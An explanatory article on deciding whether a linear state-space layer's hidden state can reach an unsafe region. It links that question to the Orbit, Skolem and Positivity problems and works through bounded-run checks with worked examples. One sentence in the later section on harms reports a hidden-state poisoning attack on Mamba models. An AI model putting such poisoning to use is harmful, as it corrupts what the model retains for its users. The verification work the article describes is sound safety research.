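# Can a linear state-space model's hidden state reach an unsafe region? What can be decided, what is open, and how to check

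## The question and the ideas it rests on

A linear state-space model is a neural network layer that processes a sequence one step at a time. At each step, it updates a list of numbers, called its hidden state, by multiplying the list by a matrix and adding a contribution from the current input. The reachability question is whether the hidden state, started from a known value, ever enters a region marked unsafe. For some kinds of region, a fast algorithm decides every case. For others, including regions described by a single linear equation, no one has found an algorithm that always works or proved that none exists.

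### The update, the orbit and the target

Let h(t) be the hidden state at step t, a vector with d entries, and let x(t) be the input at that step. The layer computes

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B x(t).

Here A is the d × d transition matrix, and B converts the input into a vector of the same length as the state. An ordinary recurrent network applies a squashing function such as tanh to the right-hand side at every step. Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023) removed that function in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, which gave them this rule. Test accuracy on ListOps, one of the tasks in a benchmark for long sequences, rose from 43.9 to 50.4 per cent. Their networks are still nonlinear as a whole, because nonlinear blocks sit between the recurrent layers, but the state evolves linearly within each layer, and the mathematics depends on this linearity.

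Large language models now include state-space layers. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites hybrid models from NVIDIA, Tencent, the Kimi team and others that match pure transformers and are much more efficient. In the Mamba models, the matrix A changes with the input, which is why they are called "selective". The case where A is fixed is simpler and has an older theory.

Without input, the rule becomes h(t+1) = A h(t). Starting from h, the hidden state takes the values h, Ah, A²h, A³h and so on. This sequence is called the orbit of h, and A and h determine all of it.

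The unsafe set, or target, can be a single point, a subspace, a hyperplane, a half-space or a polytope. A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set through the origin. A hyperplane is the set of states that satisfy one linear equation. It has one dimension fewer than the whole space, such as a line in the plane or a plane in three dimensions. A half-space is everything on one side of a hyperplane, and a polytope is a region with flat faces, such as a box. For every shape, the question is whether Aⁿh lies in the target at some step n, with no upper limit on n.

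### A two-dimensional example

The following matrix is small enough to follow by hand:

A = 0.9 × [[0.6, −0.8], [0.8, 0.6]], with starting state h = (1, 0).

The inner matrix rotates the plane by about 53.13 degrees, the angle with cosine 0.6 and sine 0.8. The factor 0.9 then shortens the state by a tenth.

| Step | State | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.54, 0.72) | 0.9 |
| 2 | (−0.2268, 0.7776) | 0.81 |
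| 3 | (−0.6823, 0.2566) | 0.729 |

The orbit spirals towards the origin without reaching it. Real layers also shrink and rotate the state. Lahoti and colleagues show that the transition matrix in Mamba-3 is a shrinking factor times a matrix with 2×2 rotation blocks along its diagonal, where the factor and the angles depend on the input. The example is one such block with the factor and angle held fixed.

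Eigenvalues describe this behaviour for a matrix of any size. An eigenvalue of A is a number λ, possibly complex, for which some non-zero vector v satisfies Av = λv. A real eigenvalue stretches or shrinks the state along a fixed direction. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in conjugate pairs, and each pair also rotates the state in a plane, as *Dynamic Analysis and an Eigen Initializer for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) explains for recurrent networks. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0.54 ± 0.72i. Their absolute value, 0.9, is the shrinking factor, and their angles are ±53.13 degrees.

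### From a hyperplane to a sequence of numbers

Suppose the target is the hyperplane of all states s with c·s = 0, where c is a fixed vector of weights and the dot stands for the weighted sum of the entries. Instead of following the whole state, one can record a single number at each step:

u(n) = c·Aⁿh.

The orbit is on the hyperplane at step n exactly when u(n) = 0.

These numbers form a linear recurrence sequence, in which each term is a fixed linear combination of the d terms before it. The smallest such d is the order of the sequence. The Fibonacci numbers have order 2, since each is the sum of the previous two.

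The reason lies in the Cayley–Hamilton theorem. Every square matrix has a characteristic polynomial, whose roots are its eigenvalues, and the theorem states that the matrix satisfies its own polynomial. For a 3×3 matrix with characteristic polynomial x³ − a₁x² − a₂x − a₃, this gives

A³ = a₁A² + a₂A + a₃I,

where I is the identity matrix. Multiply both sides by Aⁿh on the right, then take the weighted sum with c:

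u(n+3) = a₁u(n+2) + a₂u(n+1) + a₃u(n).

In d dimensions the same two steps give a recurrence with d terms on the right. For the rotating example the polynomial is x² − 1.08x + 0.81. With c = (1, 0) the sequence is the first entry of the state, which takes the values 1, 0.54, −0.2268, −0.6823. The last value is 1.08 × (−0.2268) − 0.81 × 0.54, as the recurrence requires.

Conversely, any linear recurrence sequence of order d can be written as a linear system whose state is a vector of d consecutive terms and whose d×d matrix moves that window forward by one term. *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (Bacik, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) uses the two forms interchangeably. An algorithm that decides whether an orbit ever hits a hyperplane would therefore also decide whether a linear recurrence sequence has a zero term, which is the Skolem Problem, and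 vice versa. If the unsafe states are instead the half-space c·s < 0, the system is safe exactly when every u(n) is at least zero, and deciding this is the Positivity Problem.

A linear recurrence sequence also has a closed form, a sum of powers λⁿ, each with a coefficient that is constant or, where a root repeats, a polynomial in n. The numbers λ are the characteristic roots. For a sequence read off an orbit they are eigenvalues of A, although some eigenvalues may drop out for a particular c and h. The first entry in the example is

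u(n) = ½(0.54 + 0.72i)ⁿ + ½(0.54 − 0.72i)ⁿ = 0.9ⁿ cos(n × 53.13°).

The roots with the largest absolute value, called the dominant roots, determine the sequence's long-run behavior. If there is only one, its contribution eventually outweighs all the others, so later terms can't be zero. Here there are two dominant roots, whose powers rotate in opposite directions in the complex plane. The terms therefore keep changing sign, and ruling out an exact zero far along the sequence requires a proof.

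### What a run of the model can prove

Worrell (2023), in *Verification of Linear Dynamical Systems*, writes the hyperplane question as a two-line loop: while the first entry of x is not zero, replace x by Mx. The loop stops if and only if the orbit hits the hyperplane.

If the orbit enters the target, a run in exact arithmetic will eventually find the entry, and the step number is a proof because anyone can repeat the multiplication. A run of a million steps that finds no entry proves only that those steps are safe. Lipton (2009), in *The Orbit Problem*, explains that the search can't simply stop once the state is much larger than the target, because an orbit might go far away and still come back.

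A linear recurrence sequence can return to zero after a long run of non-zero terms. Bacik and colleagues cite a sequence due to Berstel, which starts 0, 0, 1 and continues by the rule u(n+3) = 2u(n+2) − 4u(n+1) + 4u(n). Its zeros are at steps 0, 1, 4, 6, 13 and 52. There are 38 non-zero terms between the last two zeros, even though the sequence has order only 3.

Proving safety for all time requires a certificate, a finite object that anyone can check and that proves the target is never reached. In the rotating example, let the target be every state whose second entry is at least 0.8. The first three states have second entries 0, 0.72 and 0.7776, all below 0.8. From step 3 on, the state has length at most 0.729, so its second entry can't reach 0.8. These three values and the length bound form a certificate that covers every step.

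If the target is the line where the first entry is zero, the orbit gets arbitrarily close to it, because the orbit converges to the origin and the origin lies on the line. Lengths therefore cannot show that the orbit misses the line, but remainders on division by 5 can. The first entry at step n equals 0.18ⁿ times the real part of (3 + 4i)ⁿ. Squaring 3 + 4i gives −7 + 24i, and −7 and 24 have the same remainders as 3 and 4. Each further multiplication by 3 + 4i preserves those remainders, so from step 1 on the real part always has remainder 3 and cannot be zero. At step 0 the entry is 1, so the orbit never reaches the line.

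### Decidable, undecidable and open

Both arguments were specific to one matrix and one target. A problem is decidable if a single algorithm can take any matrix, starting state and target of a given kind, always stop, and always return the right answer. It is undecidable if no such algorithm can exist, and open while nobody has proved which is the case. Plain simulation is not such an algorithm, because it stops if the state reaches the target but otherwise runs forever.

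With rational numbers as entries, reaching a given point is decidable, but the decidability of reaching a hyperplane is open in general. *What's Decidable about Discrete Linear Dynamical Systems?* (Karimov, Kelmendi and colleagues, 2022) shows that a closely related problem is undecidable. In that problem, the single starting state is replaced by a set of states described by polynomial equations and inequalities, and the question is whether some state in the set has an orbit that hits a given hyperplane at least k times. An algorithm for this would also determine whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in distinct natural numbers, and no algorithm can do that.

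"Open" therefore describes what is known now. Karimov and colleagues report that researchers conjecture the Skolem and Positivity Problems to be decidable, and many instances have already been solved, including the rotating example. The undecidability theorem for the problem with many starting states rules out a single procedure that works on all inputs, but individual instances can still be decided. For example, if the matrix halves every state and the hyperplane passes through the origin, each orbit lies entirely inside the hyperplane or entirely outside it. Standard methods for polynomial inequalities can then decide the instance by checking whether the starting set meets the hyperplane. Someone with one trained layer and one unsafe region needs an answer only for that pair.

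### A short history

Thoralf Skolem proved in 1934 that the zeros of a linear recurrence sequence of integers consist of a finite set plus possibly some complete arithmetic progressions, such as every even step. Kurt Mahler and Christer Lech later extended the theorem to wider classes of numbers. The proof shows that only finitely many zeros lie outside these progressions, but it gives no way to tell how far out the last one is. The earliest explicit statements of the Skolem Problem that Bacik and colleagues could find in print come from the mid-to-late 1970s. They note that Skolem did not ask for a method of computing the zeros, although writers often date the problem to the 1930s because his proof does not provide one.

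The question about orbits came from computer science. Michael Harrison was studying linear sequential machines, whose state changes by a linear rule, and wanted to know whether some input takes such a machine from one given state to another. In 1969 he introduced the matrix form (Chonev, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2013, *On the Complexity of the Orbit Problem*): given A, x and y, is there an n with Aⁿx = y? Harrison conjectured that an algorithm exists to decide this. According to Kannan and Lipton (1986), in *Polynomial-Time Algorithm for the Orbit Problem*, there was no progress for ten years, until Shank settled the case of 2×2 matrices.

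Ravi Kannan and Richard Lipton both arrived at Berkeley in the autumn of 1978, and Harrison was a colleague there. Lipton recalls that Harrison asked them about the orbit problem, which they had not thought about before. Kannan and Lipton (1980) proved it decidable for rational matrices of every size and gave it its present name. The 1986 journal version has an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the length of the input.

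They also hoped that solving the problem for a point might help with larger targets, including the hyperplane of the Skolem Problem. It did help for subspaces of low dimension, but the hyperplane case is still unsolved. The mathematician Terence Tao has called this "faintly outrageous", and *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (November 2026) still lists the problem's decidability as open.

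## Step one: write the layer and the unsafe region as a mathematical problem

The Orbit Problem takes an exact matrix, an exact starting state and an exact target. A trained layer is a file of weights plus the code that runs them, and whoever checks it has to extract those three objects first. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, give a definition that doubles as a list of parts. A layer has a starting state h(0), a function *gate* that produces the transition matrix, a function *inc* that produces the vector to add, and an output function φ. At step t it computes

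h(t) = gate(x(t)) · h(t−1) + inc(x(t))

and passes φ(h(t), x(t)) to the next layer. If gate returns the same matrix for every input, there is one matrix to copy. In a selective model each input has its own matrix, and an orbit exists only for inputs that hold the matrix constant or make it repeat.

### The transition matrix in the main families

For several years designers made the matrix simpler. According to Lahoti and colleagues, S4 used complex matrices with a special structure, Mamba used a real diagonal matrix, and Mamba-2 used a single number times the identity. The simpler matrices run faster, but they can't rotate the state. Lahoti and colleagues give the example of parity, the task of tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd. Rotating the state by 180 degrees at every 1 solves the task, but a matrix with real, non-negative eigenvalues can't produce that rotation. Mamba-3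 made rotation possible again.

In the table, "diagonal" means that the state matrix multiplies each entry of the state by its own number, and these numbers are the matrix's eigenvalues. LRU is the linear recurrent unit of Orvieto and colleagues. A channel is one coordinate of the layer's input, and a head is a group of channels that share a matrix.

| Family | Matrix at each step | Depends on input? | Eigenvalues | Usual size of the matrix |
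|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | Structured, not diagonal | No | Complex | 64 per channel |
| S4D | Diagonal | No | Complex | 64 per channel |
| S5 | Diagonal | No | Complex | Up to a few hundred, shared by the layer |
| LRU | Diagonal | No | Complex | A few hundred, shared by the layer |
| RetNet | Decay times rotations | No | Complex | 256 per head |
| Mamba | Diagonal | Yes | Real, between 0 and 1 | 16 per channel |
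| Mamba-2 | One number times the identity | Yes | Real, between 0 and 1 | 128 per head |
| Mamba-3 | Decay times rotations | Yes | Complex | 64 or 128 per head |
| Gated DeltaNet | α(I − βkkᵀ) | Yes | Real at each single step | 128 or 256 per head |

Gated DeltaNet computes a unit vector k, a decay α and an erasing strength β from each token. Its transition matrix multiplies the part of the state along k by α(1 − β) and the perpendicular part by α. *TIDES* (2026) explains that Mamba's underlying decay rates are constant and only the step size changes with the token.

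The recurrent layers in prominent open models of 2026 depend on their input. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and NeMo Switchyard* (Briski, 2026) announced a 30-billion-parameter model for AI agents in August. That model combines Mamba-2 layers with attention and mixture-of-experts layers, according to *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026). Kimi built its 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 model on a recurrent layer called Kimi Delta Attention. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) called K3 by far the biggest open-weight model at its release in July. The research institute Ai2 released five smaller models on 30 November. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, 80 per cent of their layers are Gated DeltaNet and 20 per cent are ordinary attention. For all of these models, a plain orbit describes the hidden state only under special inputs.

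### From a differential equation to a step matrix

Many of these layers start from a differential equation,

dh/dt = A h + B x,

in which A holds rates of change. Tokens arrive one at a time, so the code has to convert the rates into a matrix for a single step of length Δ. This conversion is called discretisation. Without input, the equation has the exact solution

h(t+Δ) = exp(ΔA) h(t), where exp(M) = I + M + M²/2 + M³/6 + …

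An eigenvalue λ of the rate matrix becomes the eigenvalue e^(Δλ) of the transition matrix. The rotating example from the previous section comes from the eigenvalues −0.105 ± 0.927i with Δ = 1, because e^(−0.105) is 0.9 and 0.927 radians is 53.13 degrees. Halving Δ changes the shrinking factor to 0.949 and the angle to 26.6 degrees.

S4D and S5 use exp(ΔA). S4 uses the trapezoidal rule, (I − ΔA/2)⁻¹(I + ΔA/2), which approximates exp(ΔA). With the same rates and Δ = 1, the trapezoidal rule gives a factor of 0.917 and an angle of just under 50 degrees, so the two rules produce different orbits from the same weights.

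The published formula may also differ from the code. Lahoti and colleagues point out that the Mamba paper gives the zero-order hold rule, while the released implementation uses another. Both rules have the transition matrix exp(ΔA), but the published one multiplies the input by A⁻¹(exp(ΔA) − I)B and the implemented one multiplies it by ΔB. For example, in a one-dimensional layer with A = −1, B = 1, Δ = 0.1 and a constant input of 1, a state starting from zero climbs towards 1 under the published rule and towards 0.1/(1 − e^(−0.1)), about 1.051, under the implemented one. If the unsafe region starts at 1.02, the state eventually enters it when the code runs, even though it never would under the published rule. The instance should therefore come from the code.

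### Stored numbers are fractions

Decision algorithms for orbits need rational or at least algebraic entries, so that a computer can test exactly whether two expressions are equal. Most instances would not meet this requirement if exp(ΔA) were used exactly. Lindemann proved in 1882 that e^a is transcendental (not a root of any non-zero polynomial with integer coefficients) for every non-zero rational a.

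But the computer that runs the layer rounds e^a to a floating-point number, which is a whole number times a power of two and therefore a rational number. For example, 0.9 becomes 7549747/8388608 in 32-bit format and 230/256, or 0.8984375, in the shorter bfloat16 format. Each format gives its own exact instance with rational entries, and the known algorithms and open questions apply to that instance.

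The difference can change the long-run behaviour. A rotation by 60 degrees returns every state to its starting point after six steps. Its matrix contains ½, which a computer stores exactly, and √3/2, which it can't. The 32-bit value of √3/2 is too small by about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, so the eigenvalues of the stored matrix have absolute value slightly below 1. Under the stored matrix, even in exact arithmetic, a nonzero state never returns to its starting point, and its length halves about every 51 million steps. An instance built from the ideal rotation is therefore a different problem, and for some targets it has a different answer. A real run also rounds after every multiplication, which raises separate questions about noise.

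A complex layer also has to be converted to real numbers. Separating the real and imaginary parts turns each complex diagonal entry into a 2×2 block like the one in the rotating example, so a complex state with 32 entries becomes a real state with 64.

For Mamba-3, the person running the check must also choose coordinates. Lahoti and colleagues prove that an implementation can leave the state unrotated and instead rotate the vectors that write to it and read from it, which takes less computation. The array in memory then only shrinks between inputs, while the state in the equations also rotates. A half-space that is fixed in one set of coordinates therefore rotates in the other. When Wang and Reid read concepts from Mamba-3 states, they accounted for this by expressing both the state and their measuring directions in the current token's rotated frame. In a reachability check, the matrix,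 the added vector and the target must likewise all use the same coordinates.

### What the input does to the problem

With no input the instance is (A, h, target) as it stands.

A constant input adds the same vector b = Bx at every step. Appending a coordinate that always equals 1 turns the update back into a pure matrix multiplication:

(h, 1) → (Ah + b, 1).

The enlarged matrix has A and b in its top rows and (0, …, 0, 1) at the bottom. Its eigenvalues are those of A together with 1. In the rotating example with b = (1, 0), the states spiral towards the update's only fixed point, (0.630, 0.986), instead of the origin. Without input, the system provably never reaches the region where the second entry is at least 0.8, but with this constant input its states at steps 0, 1 and 2 are (1, 0), (1.54, 0.72) and (1.313, 1.498), so it enters the region at step 2.

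The extra coordinate also handles thresholds. The condition c·s = θ describes a hyperplane that misses the origin unless θ is zero. In the enlarged space, the condition becomes c·s − θ·1 = 0, a hyperplane through the origin. A constant input and a threshold can share the extra coordinate, so together they raise the dimension only from d to d + 1.

If the input repeats with period p, one full period acts as a single update h → A^p h + m, where m is the combined contribution of the p inputs. The states at steps 0, p, 2p and so on form one orbit. Those at steps 1, p+1, 2p+1 and so on form another, with the same matrix A^p but a different m and a different start. There are p of these interleaved orbits, and the layer is safe if none of them reaches the target. For example, suppose a one-dimensional layer starts at zero, halves its state at each step and then adds the next input from the repeating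 sequence 1, 0. Its states are 0, 1, 0.5, 1.25, 0.625, 1.3125 and so on. The even-numbered steps approach 2/3 and the odd-numbered ones approach 4/3. Checking only at the end of each period would miss the state passing 1.3 at step 5.

The theory for periodic inputs also covers an arbitrary prompt followed by a repeating pattern. We run the prompt, take the resulting state as the initial state, and treat the remaining input as periodic.

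### Selective layers under a repeated token

If a language model's first layer is selective and the model receives the same token repeatedly, the layer gets the same vector at every step. Its gate then returns the same matrix each time, and the problem reduces to the constant-input case. Many such layers first mix the last few tokens through a short convolution, commonly over four positions. With four positions, the convolution covers only copies of that token from the fourth copy on, so the orbit starts from the state after the third. Mamba-3 has no such convolution, but its update uses both the previous and current inputs, so the added vector is constant from the second copy on.

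The resulting instance can be much smaller than the state. In Mamba-2, all the entries in one head shrink by the same factor αᵢ, so each entry has the form a·αᵢⁿ + b at step n. A weighted sum of all the layer's entries is therefore a constant plus one multiple of αᵢⁿ for each head. If a layer has 80 heads with 128 × 64 entries each, its state has 655,360 entries, but the weighted sum follows a linear recurrence of order at most 81.

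A repeated phrase of p tokens also gives p orbits, with a product of p different matrices in place of A^p. The p products contain the same factors in cyclically shifted order, so they have the same eigenvalues. For Mamba and Mamba-2 these are real and positive, because products of positive diagonal matrices are positive and diagonal. For gated DeltaNet they can be complex. For example, three tokens with α = 1 and β = ½ can have vectors k that lie in one plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Each of the three matrices then has only real eigenvalues, but their product has the pair 0.352 ± 0.037i, so the state rotates by about 6 degrees per phrase. The eigenvalue column in the table above is therefore not enough to determine whether a repeated phrase gives real eigenvalues.

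The reduction fails for deeper layers because their input comes from a layer whose own state is still changing. It also fails when someone may choose the inputs freely. Alsmann and Lange prove that this version of the problem is undecidable in general.

### Where an unsafe region could come from

One source of an unsafe region is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum c·s of the hidden state s and flags the state when the sum exceeds a threshold θ. Researchers train probes on states with known labels, such as whether the text that produced the state has some property. The flagged states form a half-space, and the Positivity Problem covers the question of whether the hidden state ever enters it.

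An unsafe region can also come from forbidden outputs. If the layer's readout is linear, each word v in the vocabulary gets a score w_v·s, and the model picks the word with the largest score. Each comparison between v's score and another word's defines a half-space, so the states that produce v form a region with flat faces. Alsmann and Lange let φ be a network of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network is linear on each of finitely many pieces, so the forbidden states form a finite union of flat-faced regions that can be checked separately. Mamba-3 models alternate their recurrent blocks with smoother nonlinear ones, so the region has curved boundaries, but one can still enclose it in a polytope. If the orbit never enters the polytope, it never enters the region, but entering the polytope doesn't prove that it enters the region.

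A third candidate is overflow, where a number exceeds the largest value its format can hold. The safe states form a box with 2d faces, and the state becomes unsafe by crossing one of them. For example, a layer may pass its state on in a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504. If an entry of that state has decay 0.99999, starts at zero and gains 1 at every step, it approaches 100,000 in exact arithmetic. After 100,000 steps it has reached about 63,200, so a test of that length misses the overflow, which happens about 6,400 steps later.

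None of these sources produces a hyperplane. An orbit moves in jumps and usually crosses the boundary without landing on it, as the rotating example did when its first entry went from 0.54 to −0.2268. Hyperplanes and smaller subspaces arise when the unsafe event is an exact equality. If the readout has a single weight vector c, the layer's output is zero exactly when c·s = 0. If it has several, the states with zero output form a smaller subspace.

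### From a region to a harm

A threshold on the hidden state is only worth checking if the state carries information that a weighted sum can pick out. Wang and Reid tested this on Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 with the Jacobian lens. They averaged, over 1,000 prompts, how a small change in one layer's state affects the vector from which the model computes its output. The average is a matrix that converts any state into scores for every word in the vocabulary. The final normalisation rescales all the scores without changing their order, so the states that give a particular word the highest score form a region with flat faces.

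They then gave the models questions whose answer depends on an unstated intermediate idea. One question was about the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle, where the intermediate idea is Seattle. In one layer of Mamba-2, Seattle ranked first in the hidden state from the end of the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how reliably such ideas showed up, the Mamba-2 hidden state scored 0.795 for arithmetic and 0.706 for correcting typos. The same kind of lens applied to the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer, scored 0.460 and 0.303. The hidden state scored only 0.101 for poetry.

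Other attempts to read the state directly have failed. *Lost in State Space* (2026) trained probes on the raw final state of a small frozen Mamba model. The probes learned only to predict the most common class, which the paper confirmed from their errors. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) found no clear meaning in the raw state of models trained on a recall task, but a clear pattern appeared after projection onto the vocabulary. These results are compatible with Wang and Reid's. A linear map followed by a weighted sum is still a weighted sum of the original entries, so a useful half-space can exist even where training on labelled examples doesn't find it. An off-the-shelf probe therefore may not supply a good threshold.

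The content of the state can also cause damage. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) reports that some short inputs overwrite much of the state, after which the model can no longer retrieve earlier information.

Showing that entering a region causes a particular behaviour is much harder. Wang and Reid tested this on two-step questions by editing the state and the residual stream together to swap one intermediate idea for another, then checking whether the model gave the answer that fits the new idea. It did so in 6 of 90 trials for Mamba-1, 7 for Mamba-2, 6 for Mamba-3 and 15 for the Nemotron hybrid. These rates are low partly because the models were weak at the task, answering between 20 and 49 of the 90 questions correctly before any edit. In a simpler naming task, a stronger edit brought the target word into Mamba-2's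 five likeliest next words in 333 of 335 trials. On the two-step questions, though, the stronger edit often made models output the new idea itself instead of the answer. A state in the "Seattle" region therefore makes the word "Seattle" available to the model but doesn't determine how the model uses it.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) calls linear readouts largely descriptive, and *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) says that some components of the state are hard to observe from the output. If a region differs from its surroundings only in those components, the state could enter it with almost no visible effect on the output. The exact theory applies most directly to repeated tokens, but a probe trained on states from ordinary text has no established meaning on the states that follow a million copies of one word. Even if a proof shows that the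 orbit avoids the half-space, it only establishes a fact about the probe's score, and whether that score tracks a harm has to be tested empirically.

### From layer, input and region to a named problem

In the table, d is the dimension of the real state after all conversions, s(n) is the state at step n, and m is the largest number the format can hold. The unsafe half-space here excludes its boundary. If the boundary is also unsafe, safety requires every term to be strictly positive instead of non-negative.

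| Layer and input | Unsafe region | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed matrix, no input | One exact state | Orbit Problem in dimension d |
| Fixed matrix, no input | Several equations c·s = 0 at once | Subspace Orbit Problem in dimension d |
| Fixed matrix, no input | c·s = 0 | Skolem Problem, order at most d |
| Fixed matrix, no input or constant input | c·s = θ | Skolem Problem, order at most d + 1 |
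| Fixed matrix, no input or constant input | Probe score c·s > θ | Positivity Problem for θ − c·s(n), order at most d + 1 |
| Fixed matrix, no input or constant input | Forbidden output with a linear readout | Reaching a polytope in dimension d + 1 |
| Fixed matrix, no input or constant input | Overflow: some entry above m or below −m | 2d Positivity Problems, each of order at most d + 1 |
| Fixed matrix, input of period p | Any of the above | p problems of the same kind, each with matrix A^p |
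| Selective first layer, one repeated token | Any of the above | The constant-input problem, once any convolution has filled |
| Selective first layer, repeated phrase of p tokens | Any of the above | p problems, each with a product of p matrices |
| Any layer with freely chosen inputs, or a deeper layer | Any of the above | No single orbit, so none of these problems applies directly |

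## Step two: check the eigenvalues, because a bounded run often settles the matter

Most trained recurrent layers are stable, meaning every eigenvalue of the transition matrix has absolute value below 1. Under a constant input, a stable layer's state converges to a limit. If that limit lies outside the target, only finitely many steps need checking, and a short calculation gives how many.

Designers usually guarantee stability through the formulas they choose for the eigenvalues. In the linear recurrent unit, each eigenvalue has absolute value exp(−exp(ν)) (*Recurrent neural networks*, 2024). This is always below 1, so the layer is stable whatever value training finds for ν. *Mamba Modulation* (2025) notes that Mamba's formula gives the same guarantee.

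### The limit and the length of the run

Suppose a constant input adds the vector b at every step. A state h* that the update leaves unchanged satisfies h* = Ah* + b, so

h* = (I − A)⁻¹b.

The inverse exists because 1 is not an eigenvalue of A. Without input, h* is the origin. Subtracting h* = Ah* + b from h(n+1) = Ah(n) + b removes b, and repeating the step n times gives

h(n) − h* = Aⁿ(h(0) − h*).

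Let ‖Aⁿ‖ be the largest factor by which Aⁿ can lengthen a vector. For a stable matrix there are numbers C and ρ < 1 with ‖Aⁿ‖ ≤ Cρⁿ for every n, so the distance from h(n) to h* is at most Cρⁿ‖h(0) − h*‖. Let δ be the distance from h* to the nearest point of the target, including the target's boundary. Once the bound falls below δ, the orbit can no longer touch the target. This happens when

n > log(C‖h(0) − h*‖/δ) / log(1/ρ).

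Checking the steps up to that number decides the question for all time.

In the rotating example, A multiplies every vector's length by 0.9, so C = 1 and ρ = 0.9. The orbit starts at (1, 0), at distance 1 from its limit, the origin. Let the target be all states whose first coordinate is at most −0.7. Then δ = 0.7 and the formula gives 3.39, so checking steps 0 to 3 is enough, because from step 4 on the state's length is at most 0.9⁴ = 0.656. The first coordinates at steps 0 to 3 are 1, 0.54, −0.227 and −0.682, so the orbit never reaches the target. If the threshold is −0.5 instead, the formula gives steps 0 to 6 to check, and the orbit enters the target at step 3.

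With the constant input b = (1, 0), the limit is (0.630, 0.986), and the starting state is 1.053 from it. For the target "second coordinate at least 1.8", δ is 0.814 and the formula gives 2.45, so only steps 0, 1 and 2 need checking. The second coordinates at those steps are 0, 0.72 and 1.498, all below 1.8, so the orbit never enters the target.

If h* lies strictly inside the target, the orbit must enter it, and we can find the step at which it does by running the model. If h* lies on the boundary, δ is zero and the formula gives no bound.

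### Finding C and ρ

For diagonal matrices and shrinking rotations, C = 1 works and ρ is the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue. Other matrices can lengthen the state before they shrink it. The only eigenvalue of [[0.5, 10], [0, 0.5]] is 0.5, but the matrix takes (0, 1) to (10, 0.5) in one step.

A safe method is to compute powers of A until one of them, Aᵏ, has norm q < 1. Then ‖Aⁿ‖ ≤ C · q^⌊n/k⌋, where C is the largest norm among I, A, …, Aᵏ⁻¹ and ⌊n/k⌋ is the number of complete blocks of k steps. In this example, A⁸ has norm about 0.625 and C is about 10. If the state starts at distance 1 from the limit and δ = 1, checking steps 0 to 39 is enough.

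Control engineers face the same problem when they have to keep a machine within its limits. Ossareh and Kolmanovsky (2023), in *On Complexity Bounds for the Maximal Admissible Set of Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, give a method that needs no norms. Suppose a weighted sum u(n) = c·Aⁿh has to stay between −θ and θ. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, high powers of A are combinations of lower ones, so one can write

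Aᵐ⁺¹ = α₀I + α₁A + … + αₘAᵐ.

The same coefficients then give u(n+m+1) from the m+1 values before it. If the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most 1 and those m+1 values lie between −θ and θ, the next value does too, and so do all later ones.

For the rotating example, A² = 1.08A − 0.81I, and the absolute values of the coefficients total 1.89, which is above the limit of 1. Multiplying by A and substituting for A² gives A³ = 0.356A − 0.875I, with a total of 1.23. Repeating this gives A⁴ = −0.490A − 0.289I, with a total of 0.78. Any weighted sum of the state's coordinates that stays within ±θ for four consecutive steps therefore stays there forever, whatever the weights, the starting state and θ. At steps 1 to 4 the first coordinate is 0.54, −0.227, −0.682 and −0.553. These are all within ±0.7, which proves again that it never reaches −0.7.

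Ossareh and Kolmanovsky tested the method on 16,000 random stable systems with up to eight dimensions, and for at least half of them it gave the exact number of steps needed. For constant inputs, they require the limit to keep a relative margin ε from the thresholds. The coefficients may then total at most ε/(2 − ε), which is about 0.005 for a margin of 1 per cent.

The paper's second method tracks a quadratic measure of distance that shrinks by a factor σ at each step. The paper sets σ to the square of the largest absolute eigenvalue, but the proof works only for matrices that commute with their transpose. For [[0.5, 10], [0, 0.5]], this shortcut gives σ = 0.25, while the general formula gives 0.997. A checker should use the general formula, because the shortcut can end the run too early.

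### Run lengths in real layers

Layers with long memory need longer runs. Orvieto and colleagues note that a layer can learn long-range dependencies only if its eigenvalues have absolute values close to 1. *Retentive Network* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced RetNet, in which each head has a fixed decay γ, ranging from 31/32 to 511/512 in the paper's language models. The state gets a thousand times closer to its limit in 218 steps in the fastest-decaying head and 3,534 in the slowest. If 511/512 were stored in bfloat16, it would round to 1 and the state would not shrink at all, so the eigenvalues to test are those of the stored matrix.

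In Mamba, the length of the run also depends on the token, which sets the step size Δ. An entry with decay rate 1 shrinks a thousandfold in 7 steps if the repeated token gives Δ = 1, but takes 6,908 steps if it gives Δ = 0.001. *Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures* (2026) found that the learned rates in Mamba-370M spread over a broad range, with no single characteristic time. The slowest entry that affects the target determines how long the run must be.

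### A hyperplane through the limit is as hard as ever

Suppose there is no input and the target is the hyperplane c·s = 0. The limit is then the origin, which lies on the target. If we multiply A by a positive number k, then

c·(kA)ⁿh = kⁿ(c·Aⁿh).

Dividing any matrix by a large enough number k makes it stable. This divides the nth state by kⁿ, which is never zero, so the new orbit hits the hyperplane at the same steps as the old one. An algorithm that decided the hyperplane question for all stable matrices would therefore solve the whole Skolem Problem.

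Berstel's sequence, the order-3 example with six zeros, has a largest root of absolute value 1.757. Halving the matrix changes its rule to v(n+3) = v(n+2) − v(n+1) + ½v(n). The largest root now has absolute value 0.879, so the system is stable, but the zeros stay at the same six steps. Bacik and colleagues scale in the other direction, multiplying the terms of a rational sequence by growing powers of a whole number, which makes them integers without moving the zeros.

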